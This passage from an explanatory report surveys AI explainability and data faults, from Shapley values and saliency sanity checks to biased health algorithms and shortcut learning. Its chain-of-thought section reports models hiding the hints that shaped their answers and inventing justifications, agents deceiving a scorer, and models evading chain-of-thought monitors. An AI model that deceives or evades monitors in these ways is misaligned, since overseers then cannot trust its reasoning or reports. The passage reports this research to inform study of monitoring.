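The number of sets also doubles with each feature. The 46 features in the pneumonia data would produce about 70 trillion sets, so in general the software has to estimate the contributions from a sample. An older method, LIME, fits a small linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around one case. Lundberg and Lee show that this kind of fitting produces Shapley values with a particular choice of weights.

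In the example, the −4 for asthma could alert a doctor to the dangerous pattern, but only if the doctor was looking at an asthmatic patient and understood that the number describes the model. Someone who took it as a fact about medicine would conclude that asthma protects people.

### Counterfactual explanations

A person refused a bank loan may care less about how much each input contributed to the decision than about what would have changed it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision. In the paper's example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and says that it would have offered the loan to someone with an income of £45,000.

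To find such a statement, a program starts with the applicant's data and searches for the smallest change that produces the desired answer, holding the other inputs constant. The program has to run the model but does not have to describe how it works, so the lender can keep that secret. Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. They argued that EU data protection law gave people no binding right to an explanation, a gap that Article 86 of the AI Act now partly fills.

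Somebody has to decide what counts as the smallest change, such as whether £15,000 more income is a bigger change than five more years in the same job. The nearest alternative may also be useless, for example if the applicant would have to be younger. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving several different counterfactuals and considering which facts the person can change.

This freedom of choice is a weakness for safety. A counterfactual could have exposed the asthma problem by showing that the model would have put this patient in the high-risk group if the patient did not have asthma. But the search might instead have found that a slightly higher temperature had the same effect, which would not have alarmed any doctor.

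### The study of a network's components

SHAP and counterfactuals compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the calculations in between. In 2021, *Interpretable Machine Learning* listed "disentanglement", which means getting separate parts of a network to stand for separate concepts, among the field's main unsolved problems.

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, and a single number rarely has one clear meaning. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. They label each item based on the texts that activate it most strongly. To test whether the item affects the model's answer, they then strengthen, weaken or replace it and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

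In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked a Claude model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal features representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features representing California, the model answered "Sacramento". They said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the same month, a team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simpler technique at detecting harmful requests. The team shifted its research away from sparse autoencoders.

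Developers have nevertheless begun to use such methods in safety checks. Before releasing a model in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal signs that the model recognised a test, and found that it then misbehaved somewhat more often. This is useful evidence about one kind of behaviour, but it falls far short of explaining how a large model works. In 2026, the outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face incident still relied on the agents' messages, their written reasoning and interviews with staff.

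### The case against requiring explanations

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine rightly uses treatments nobody can explain, as long as careful tests show they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain.

Convincing explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false.

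London concluded that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain puts patients at risk. He called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". He still wanted regulators to limit each model to tasks for which tests have shown it to be accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would test each model on varied data, run trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking the model after release.

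He also answered the pneumonia case, arguing that the model was right about asthmatics' risk of death under normal care and that the mistake was using it to decide who needed that care. Caruana (2022) partly agrees, describing such a model in lecture slides as correct for actuarial uses, such as health insurance, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to make treatment decisions.

London seems right about what went wrong, but his point weakens the case for explanation less than he suggests. A careful statistician might have realised at the outset that deaths after treatment are a poor guide to the risk without treatment, but the team learned from the readable rule which patients that mistake would endanger.

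The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people want explanations in order to achieve other goals, which they can often achieve in other ways. For instance, a bank worried about discrimination can compare its refusal rates for different groups and check its training data for bias without knowing how the model calculates each score. Like Lipton, she also doubts that the idea of "interpretability" is clear enough to serve as a requirement.

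The pneumonia case partly supports her, since the team discovered the problem without explaining the neural network. However, comparing groups only finds problems in the groups that someone thinks to compare. Doctors who believed asthma was dangerous had no obvious reason to check whether a model treated it as protective.

### What trials leave out

The main reply to London is that a trial covers only the conditions it sampled. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it may stop people from ensuring that a model generalises. Drug trials have the same limit, because patients in a clinic often differ from those in a trial. But a hospital software update can also change a model's inputs, while it has no effect on a drug's chemistry.

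In the pneumonia data, for example, the recorded heart rate is zero for 91% of patients, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital began to enter real values, such as 75, the model would receive numbers that were absent from its training data. A trial of any size would not reveal this problem if the hospitals in it entered zero. Caruana and colleagues discovered the problem because the model's heart-rate curve had an odd shape.

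A trial's overall result, like a model's average accuracy, can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose asthmatics are 5% of patients, and a new model raises their death rate from 5% to 10% while lowering everyone else's from 11% to 10%. The overall death rate falls from 10.7% to 10%, so the trial looks like a success. Researchers who analysed asthmatics separately would see the harm, but only after some of those patients had died.

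London can rightly reply that developers should test in more hospitals, report results for more groups, and monitor the model afterwards. But they can't test everything, and an explanation can help them decide what to test, so explanations and trials work better together than either does alone.

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) argues that a less accurate model could save more lives if doctors understand it better. An accurate model helps patients only if doctors use it well, and doctors may ignore a model they don't understand, even when following it would give better results. Some doctors may also not need high accuracy. In one study the paper cites, a pathologist was content for a tool just to point out suspicious areas, since the pathologist would examine them personally.

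This is a good objection to choosing models by accuracy alone. It is weaker against London, because the trials he wants would measure patients' health, and a model that doctors ignored would do badly in them. For post-hoc explanations, the objection also depends on whether the explanations are faithful and help people catch errors, which are empirical questions.

London disagrees with Doshi-Velez and Kim less than it seems, since all three accept an opaque system that people have validated well enough. Whether the validation is enough depends on how closely the test conditions match the conditions of use. A trial may be enough for a tool that reads one kind of scan on one kind of machine, but it can't be for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. Nobody can yet explain most of what such a model does, either.

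## Whether explanations are true to the model and help people catch errors

An explanation makes a system safer only if it accurately describes what the model did and someone who reads it notices the errors it exposes. A doctor may act on a convincing but inaccurate explanation, or read an accurate one and miss the model's error. Researchers have found both problems in tests.

### Image explanations that ignore the model

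A saliency map is a heat map of the pixels that matter most to an image model's prediction. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed slightly. Researchers often judged such maps by eye, so a map that highlighted the bird in a bird photograph seemed to be working.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. Once all the weights were random, the network retained nothing it had learned, so a map that reflected that learning should have changed a great deal. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a network to memorise them. This network did no better than guessing on new images, so its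 maps should also have looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM, a method that uses one of the network's late layers, passed the test. Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks the outlines in a picture without using a model or training data.

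With two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird's outline was still visible in the map after the team had randomised several layers. But almost as soon as randomisation began, the map's marking of pixels as counting for or against the prediction became unrelated to the original. Both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map, and a viewer could easily mistake the map for a sound explanation.

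*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, argued that the outcome of the sanity checks depends on the task. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps for trained networks looked different from those for a random network. The earlier criticism of that method may therefore have been too harsh. However, this test works only because its designers know which object matters, and nobody has a correct map to compare with for a real medical scan. A map's plausible appearance is still poor evidence that it is faithful to the model, and even passing the original test shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

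### Explanation methods that disagree

People who explain predictions from tables of data, such as loan applications, have a similar problem. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One described two explanations that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing a loan.

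The team developed measurements based on these complaints. Suppose one method lists the main reasons for a defendant's high risk score as prior offences, age and time in jail, in that order, and another lists age, prior offences and sex. Two of the three features appear in both lists, so the "feature agreement" is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both, so the "rank agreement" is 0. Stricter versions also require the methods to agree on whether each feature raised or lowered the score.

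Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four datasets, including COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 American defendants. The methods agreed fairly well on the top five features, but this means little because two random lists of five from seven features would share 71% of them on average. The order of the features is more informative. For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position.

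For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. But two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule to choose between them, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

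Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is unfaithful, because they may measure different things. For example, a lender's model might add 50 points for any income above £30,000. For an applicant who earns £60,000, the gradient of the score with respect to income is zero, because a slightly different income wouldn't change the score. SHAP would give income a large positive contribution, because the applicant gets more points for income than applicants get on average. Both results are accurate, but an applicant or auditor who is told only that income "didn't matter" would be misled about the decision.

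*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This would give practitioners more consistent answers, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Training for agreement could also remove the disagreements that currently prompt auditors to look more closely.

### What reasoning models leave out

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by changing something they know will affect the answer and seeing whether it appears in the reasoning.

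*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' chains of thought mention hints that influenced their answers. Researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. They attributed the answer to a Stanford professor in some hints, put it in fake metadata in others, and in others told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

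Anthropic then trained Claude to make better use of its chain of thought on hard mathematics and coding problems. Faithfulness improved at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often invented an argument for the wrong answer instead.

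These were quiz questions that the models could often answer without reasoning at length. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may be unable to keep its real reasons out of its chain of thought on harder tasks, where it needs that reasoning to reach an answer.

A larger study found much higher rates. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 models with downloadable weights 498 questions and six types of hint. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The rate at which a model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and bigger models were not reliably more faithful. The type of hint also mattered. (The table omits the sixth type, which reordered the options and seldom changed an answer.)

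| What the hint told the model | Cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models thus disclosed hints most often when the hints involved cheating, which is somewhat reassuring for monitoring misconduct. The low disclosure rate for the professor's hint is more worrying in ordinary use. A doctor who mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking a model for a second opinion may get clinical reasoning that doesn't mention that the doctor's suggestion influenced the answer.

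R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's study, nearly twice the rate Anthropic had reported. Young suggests three reasons: his hints were more explicit, the model may have been updated, and his judge, another language model, applied a broader definition of acknowledgement. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same transcripts in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by another.

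Researchers therefore can't compare 39% in one study with 75% in another and conclude that models have become more honest. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, though not completely. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (January 2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues more often than older models did. Rewording the judge's instructions changed all the models' scores by similar amounts, so the wording didn't explain the difference. Young's rankings changed because he compared whole scoring methods, which differ more than two wordings of the same instructions.

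Where a model acknowledges a hint also matters. A rough keyword search in *Lie to Me* found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. A related analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found no acknowledgement in either place in 11.8% of the cases. Several large developers now show users only a summary of the chain of thought, so users may never see the part most likely to mention the hint.

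Models also give unfaithful reasons without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?*, a paper from August 2026, cites earlier work in which leading models answered "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" It also reports its own cases in which the chain of thought omitted important parts of a decision. These are individual examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

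High accuracy doesn't show that a model's reasoning is faithful. *RFEval* (2026) inserted faulty reasoning into models' chains of thought, which should lead a model to answer wrongly if its answer depends on that reasoning. After allowing for differences between models and tasks, the study found no clear relation between accuracy and faithfulness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) also found no consistent link between faithfulness and correct answers, though models tended to be more uncertain about their less faithful answers.

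A chain of thought may be useful to a safety team even if it doesn't fully describe the model's computation, which is the idea behind monitorability. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) measured monitorability mainly by asking a second model to read the chain and decide whether a hint had influenced the answer. They multiplied the share of influenced answers that this monitor correctly identified by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identified. Guessing would score 0.25 and a perfect monitor would score 1.

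Researchers trained two small models with rewards for correct answers. One model's monitoring score peaked at 0.64, roughly what a monitor would score if it were right 80% of the time on both kinds of answer. Most of the improvement came early in training. It depended heavily on the training data, and varied data and instruction-following exercises helped most. Greater ability did not reliably make a model easier to monitor. The researchers linked the improvement to more predictable responses and closer attention to the prompt. It did not seem to come from answers depending more on the written reasoning. A monitor can therefore become more accurate without the chain of thought becoming a truer record of how the model reached its answer.

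A chain of thought is therefore better at revealing misconduct than at ruling it out. If an agent writes that it plans to deceive a scorer and then does so, as agents did in the Hugging Face incident, investigators have good evidence of misconduct, but innocent-looking text is much weaker evidence that an agent behaved well. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra class of models could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that told the model to try. The company called for auditing methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

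### Whether people notice the errors

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person reading it. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised online study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For most patients, they also saw an AI model's estimates.

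The researchers had deliberately biased some of these estimates. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas that had supposedly influenced the model. For the biased models, the maps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that something was wrong.

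| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians had lost. The 95% confidence interval was −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the study found no clear benefit but can't rule out a useful one. This is a more serious problem for explainability than heat maps that don't reflect the model, because these heat maps did contain a warning and most clinicians didn't act on it.

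The clinicians worked through written cases online, without real patients or colleagues to consult. Two-thirds of them didn't know AI models could be systematically biased, and training might have helped them read the heat maps. Telling them plainly that the model was relying on the patient's age might also have worked better than showing them a coloured patch on an X-ray.

But plain statements about a model can fail too. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model that added up weighted features. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's estimate. The model used either two or eight features, such as the number of bathrooms. The researchers kept its predictions the same in every version, so any difference in people's behaviour had to come from what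 they could see.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting what it would do, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when it was good. When the model badly mispriced an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, participants who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the mistake. The researchers suspected that the weights overloaded participants with information, leaving them less attention for the apartment's unusual features.

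Studies of doctors suggest that the form of an explanation can change how much they rely on a model without making them better at judging when to rely on it. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area highlighted, while others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, physicians diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly with highlighting and 85.3% with earlier images. Neither kind of explanation protected them well from wrong advice, which lowered accuracy to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. No group received the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations helped or hurt overall.

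Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI in many fields. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference. The average covers very different tasks and explanations, so some designs may well help. But a developer who claims that explanations will help users catch errors should have to show that they do so in the particular system.

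These results are consistent with the pneumonia case, because the doctors there had a different task. They examined a general rule about asthma before anyone used the model, and had time to discuss why it might have arisen. Jabbour's clinicians had to find an error in one patient's prediction while also making a diagnosis. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence against relying on explanations at the bedside than against using them to inspect a model before release.

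### Rudin's case against post-hoc explanation

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that post-hoc explanation is itself at fault. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly would be equivalent to it, making the opaque model unnecessary, so an explanation must be wrong in some cases. If a simpler model used as an explanation agrees with the original on 90% of inputs, it misrepresents the original on the other 10%, and a user may not know which inputs those are.

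Even a stand-in model that always gives the same answers as the original may reach them differently. Rudin's example was an investigation of COMPAS, the software behind the risk scores mentioned above, by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica fitted its own model to the scores and concluded that they depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might instead use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. She also criticised saliency maps for showing which parts of an input a network uses but not how it uses them. For consequential decisions, she wanted developers to use intrinsically interpretable models, and she denied that this usually reduces accuracy.

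Her argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against methods like LIME, which replace a model with a simpler one, and weaker against partial explanations. A lender can check the statement "you would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" by running its model with that income. The statement may be true even though it leaves out almost everything else the model does.

She has a good answer to the sanity checks. A reader of an additive model sees the curves that produce the prediction, so no separate picture could stay the same while the model changes. She can also answer much of the disagreement problem, because someone with a readable model doesn't have to choose between LIME and SHAP. A readable model's weights can still mislead, as in Lipton's flu example.

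The problem she describes applies to language models, but her solution can't be used for them because nobody knows how to build a general-purpose language model that a person can follow weight by weight.

Jabbour's study falls somewhere in between. Clinicians might have found a rule such as "aged 80 or over: pneumonia likely" easier to reject than a heat map, but the researchers didn't test a readable model.

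The apartment experiments are the hardest for Rudin to explain because they used the kind of model she recommends, with as few as two features and its weights shown on the screen. Her best reply is that the people who need to read a model are those who can correct it, such as the doctors who changed the weight on asthma, and that online volunteers pricing one apartment at a time are a poor test of whether reading it helps them. This defence is reasonable, but it requires someone to inspect the model. A hospital that buys a readable model and leaves busy staff to spot its mistakes may be no safer than one that buys an opaque model.

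## How faulty data cause safety failures

Many unnoticed errors in a model's output begin in its data. In the pneumonia case, the records were accurate, but they described patients whom good care had kept alive. Other datasets leave people out, carry wrong labels, or contain clues that disappear when the model is used somewhere new. Attackers can poison the data, but most faults are accidental. They are hard to catch because the test data usually contain the same faults.

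### Missing groups

Suppose a system makes mistakes for 2% of the users in a large group and 30% of those in a small one, and the small group makes up 5% of all users. The average error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%

Suppose a model has a 2% error rate for a group that makes up 95% of people and a 30% error rate for the remaining 5%. Its developer can truthfully report 96.6% accuracy, even though the error rate is fifteen times as high for the smaller group. Training tends to preserve this gap because it usually minimises the average error. Cutting the larger group's error rate from 2% to 1% lowers the average by 0.95 percentage points, while halving the smaller group's rate from 30% to 15% lowers it by only 0.75.

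*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the classic demonstration, tested three commercial programs in 2017 that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of the faces in one existing benchmark and 86% in another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist decided the final skin-type labels.

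| Error rate | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of one of the older benchmarks. If IBM's error rate for each group stayed the same, its average error on that benchmark's mix of faces would be about 5%, less than half its average error on the new benchmark.

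Poor photographs don't seem to explain the gap. Among the South African portraits, which were of consistently good quality, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Missing training data are a likely cause, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not confirm this because none of the companies described its training data. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested newer versions of the three programs in 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, which shows that much of the gap was fixable.

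Face recognition is a different task, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019, NIST tested nearly 200 face recognition algorithms on more than 18 million images, and most performed differently for different groups. The best algorithms are now very accurate on good photographs. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, the top performer in March 2026 missed about one true match in 500 when comparing police mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million.

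False match rates in face recognition still differ widely between demographic groups, and a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest. NIST measures these rates by comparing photos of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For the best algorithm of March 2025, the false match rate was about 1 in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about 1 in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten best algorithms, the rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

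Some of these ratios may be exaggerated. Estimates for narrow groups are noisy, cameras differ between countries, and a visa photograph filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation of American Scientists that his company finds a racial gap of only about 1.5 times in practice. He has a commercial interest in reporting a small gap, but NIST's figures do come from particular collections of photographs and may not hold elsewhere.

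Training data is only one cause of errors in face recognition. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to anatomically similar faces, and names under-representation in training data as one reason an algorithm may confuse people in one group more than in another. Missed matches depend more on the photograph, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin. A dataset can also be unbalanced even if it has the same number of faces from each group. One dataset contained equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Indian and Asian faces consistently appeared larger in the picture.

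### Labels that measure the wrong thing

A dataset can include everyone and still have a label that measures the wrong thing. For example, a hospital might offer extra help to anyone whose predicted cost for the next year is at least $8,000. Two equally ill patients could then fall on different sides of that threshold because their groups receive different amounts of care.

| | Group A | Group B |
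|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Spending per condition | $2,000 | $1,600 |
| Yearly cost | $8,000 | $6,400 |
| Conditions needed to qualify | 4 | 5 |

Even a model that predicts both patients' costs perfectly will select the first for help and reject the second, because cost is wrongly used as a measure of illness.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a commercial product widely used in American hospitals to select patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The product used one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs, and race was not among its inputs.

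In the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients therefore had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8.

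Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by the number of recorded conditions, which is also a proxy, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses. But laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

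Checking the product's predictions against its training label, cost, would not have revealed the problem. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the model predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The team discovered the problem only because it had the model's inputs, scores and training label, along with separate health records, which outside researchers seldom get.

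The team then trained three new models on the same patients, each with a different label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters only if the programme is meant to save money. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on total cost.

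Doctors corrected little of the bias, although they made many of the enrolment decisions. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 26.9% if they had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

### Shortcuts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams announced models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many of these models had been trained on images of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) rebuilt such a dataset, with 112,120 images of uninfected patients from a single American hospital and 408 images of infected patients that others had gathered from scientific articles and websites.

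If X-rays of infected patients come from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, any consistent difference between the sources separates the two groups perfectly. A model that learned only to recognise the source would score 100% on test images from the same collection, but do no better than guessing in a hospital that treats both kinds of patient. The models that DeGrave and colleagues trained did somewhat better than guessing on X-rays from other hospitals, but lost half of their predictive performance.

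Heat maps suggested that the models often relied on the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which had a different style in each source, and on the edges of the image, where patients' positions differed. Since such maps can mislead, the team also edited the X-rays. Swapping the side markers between an infected and an uninfected image moved the predictions in the expected direction, and by more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

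The team expected better results from a second dataset, whose infected and uninfected images both came from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on it also did well on test images from the same dataset but badly on images from elsewhere. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, had the same problem.

Testing a model at another hospital helps, but it can miss a shortcut that also works there. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a model that recognises sex from an X-ray will appear to detect the disease at both. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise sex in images from new hospitals. They concluded that developers should have to inspect what a medical model relies on before anyone uses it on patients. Their study supports this conclusion because they followed up the heat maps with experiments.

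The later paper *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a way to look for shortcuts in data before training a diagnostic model. The researchers trained networks to respond to a single irrelevant property, such as an image's sharpness. If one of these networks can distinguish infected from uninfected images, the property is a possible shortcut. They found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can only rule out shortcuts that someone thought to test for. One of the three datasets, BIMCV, was also the source of the infected images in DeGrave's Spanish dataset, though the uninfected images came from a separate collection.

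Models also learn shortcuts from medical data unrelated to the pandemic. In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues trained a network on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided eating refried beans or drinking beer. It scored an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Knee X-rays show no direct evidence of either habit, so the network was probably using traces of the clinic, the X-ray machine or the patient's sex and race. In the same year, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues reported that medical imaging models use demographic traits as shortcuts. Developers could remove the resulting unfairness for patients like those in the training data, but the correction often failed at other hospitals.

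### Wrong labels and faulty tests

Sometimes the label is wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for such errors in ten popular test sets. Their software flagged examples where a model's confident prediction contradicted the label, and people then checked those examples. An average of at least 3.3% of the labels in each test set were wrong. The true figure is probably higher, since the software could miss errors.

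If 3.3% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that gives only correct answers will score 96.7%. A model that scores 99% must have given some of the same wrong answers as the labels, so among the highest-scoring models, a higher score can mean a less accurate model.

Removing or correcting the wrong labels did not change the ranking of models, so the practical effect was smaller than the paper's title suggests. The ranking did change on the mislabelled examples themselves, where smaller models often gave more right answers than larger ones, apparently because the larger models had also learned the systematic mistakes in the training labels. A developer whose real data contain more of these difficult examples than the test does could therefore choose the wrong model.

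Tests for today's language models have had worse faults. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. The benchmark uses automated tests to check whether a model's code works. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

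These two faults push scores in opposite directions, so adding or subtracting a few points cannot correct for them. The audit also concentrated on problems that models failed, whereas tests that wrongly accept bad code would mostly be among the problems that models appeared to solve.

In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier now has 43 problems, down from 50. Specialists had written both benchmarks or checked them by hand, and developers had cited the scores for months before the corrections.

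An unreliable mathematics score does no direct harm, but developers use the same kind of automated test to decide whether a model can hack or help build a weapon. If such a test records successful attacks as failures, the developer may release a dangerous model believing it is harmless.

### Why the faults surface late

In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google described how small decisions about data grow into large failures, which they called data cascades. They interviewed 53 people who were building AI for uses such as healthcare, farming and lending in India, the United States and parts of Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% two or more in the same project. The figures come from people's own accounts and a non-random sample, so they don't measure how common cascades are in the industry.

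In a typical cascade, a team trains a model on clean images and deploys it where rain, dust or a drop of oil on the lens blurs the images. The team's accuracy figures don't reveal the problem, because the test images are clean too. Some cascades took two or three years to become visible, usually after the system was in use. By then the people who collected the data may have left, and fixing the fault may mean collecting it all again.

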